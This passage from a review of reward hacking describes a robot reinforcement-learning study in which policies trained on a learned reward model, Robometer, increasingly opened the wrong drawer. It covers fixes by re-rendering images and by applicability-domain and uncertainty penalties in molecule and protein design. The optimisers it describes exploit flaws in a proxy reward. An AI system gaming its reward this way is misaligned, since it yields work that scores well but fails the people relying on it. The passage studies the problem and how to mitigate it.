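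The reward tilt explains this result. If λ is small, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average for all the outcomes it can replace. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts opened neither drawer far enough and scored about 0.18, so training replaced many of them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, although it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time.

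Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In the stacking task, the untrained policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position than from the other. They predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the wrong cube stood in the favoured position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule was right in all nine studies, and they had made seven of the predictions in advance.

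### Whether unfamiliar states explain the wrong-drawer failures

Several results suggest that drift was not the main cause. The untrained policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, so this behaviour was not new. Luo and colleagues reweighted the untrained policy's attempts by reward and predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points. The actual rise, over eight training runs, was 10.2 points. A change in how often existing behaviours occurred would therefore account for most of the increase, though training may have added some new behaviour.

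The runs with 24 noise sequences are stronger evidence, because the selector could only change how often the frozen policy used each sequence. Distance from the original policy does not explain the difference between rewards. At the end of training, the KL divergence per decision was 2.46 with Robometer as the reward and 2.33 with the actual drawer opening as the reward, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.2 points with Robometer and 1.9 points with the actual drawer opening.

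Robometer's actual weakness was in matching the instruction to the right drawer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer and rescored the same recordings, those in which the robot opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75 against 0.60). This failure resembles that of Wahi's proxy B, which overrates a common output. Attempts that open the wrong drawer may still be rare in Robometer's own training data, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how far the robot's attempts were from that data. They recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object.

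Their repair corrects the images instead of restricting the policy. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and re-renders the images for Robometer to score, so opening the upper drawer earns no credit. This removed nearly all the extra wrong-drawer failures, as the last row of the table shows. Re-rendering the images without moving anything did not help. The repair requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the physical robot.

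### Molecules and proteins within a predictor's reliable range

Laboratory tests of molecules are slow and expensive, so designers usually rely on predictors. Some restrict the search to the predictor's applicability domain, the range of molecules for which it should be reliable. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero for any molecule outside this domain.

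They describe each molecule by a fingerprint that records which small chemical fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is

number of shared fragments / number of fragments found in either molecule.

Two molecules with 40 fragments each that share 30 have 50 distinct fragments between them, so their similarity is 30/50 = 0.6. A new molecule is in a predictor's domain if its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set exceeds a threshold.

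A drug needs several properties at once, and each property's predictor has its own training data. If the reliability thresholds are too high, the predictors' domains may not overlap, and no molecule will qualify. If they are too low, the predictions become unreliable. DyRAMO runs the molecule generator repeatedly with different thresholds to look for a combination in which both the thresholds and the predicted quality are high.

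Yoshizawa and colleagues used it to design drugs that block EGFR, a protein many cancer drugs target. The chosen thresholds were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for passing through cell membranes. The example molecules had good predicted properties and contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the limits, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules moved away from the training data and did not resemble known EGFR drugs.

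This comparison is weaker evidence than the robot tests because it relies on predicted properties. The similarity to known molecules also follows partly from the rule. The designs included an approved drug, so the method can find at least one molecule that works in practice. This does not show how the success rate changes with distance from the training data.

Protein designers often use a gradual penalty instead of a strict limit, much as the conservative rewards for DNA and RNA do. *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design* (Takizawa, Mori and colleagues, 2025) penalises a design in proportion to the predictor's uncertainty, which grows with distance from the training data. On data for green fluorescent protein, the search produced fewer pathological designs with the penalty than without it. In a second task, the penalised search found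 antibody variants that bound their target more strongly.

*Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026) applies a similar penalty when choosing among DNA sequences that encode the same protein. It trains ten predictors of how much protein a cell will make and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average prediction. For nine antibodies, the predictors disagreed about as little on the optimised sequences as on unoptimised ones. The search penalised this disagreement, so the result shows that the penalty worked as intended but is not independent evidence that cells would make more of the protein.

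A predictor can also extrapolate without any sign of it in its scores. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) trained a predictor of brightness on only 64 variants of green fluorescent protein, with 1 to 11 mutations each. As an optimiser added more mutations, the predicted brightness levelled off at a positive value. This is safer than a prediction that keeps rising, because the optimiser can't keep raising the score by adding mutations. But the predictor still scores heavily mutated proteins as bright, so a designer would need a separate limit on distance or a laboratory test to know where its predictions stop being reliable.
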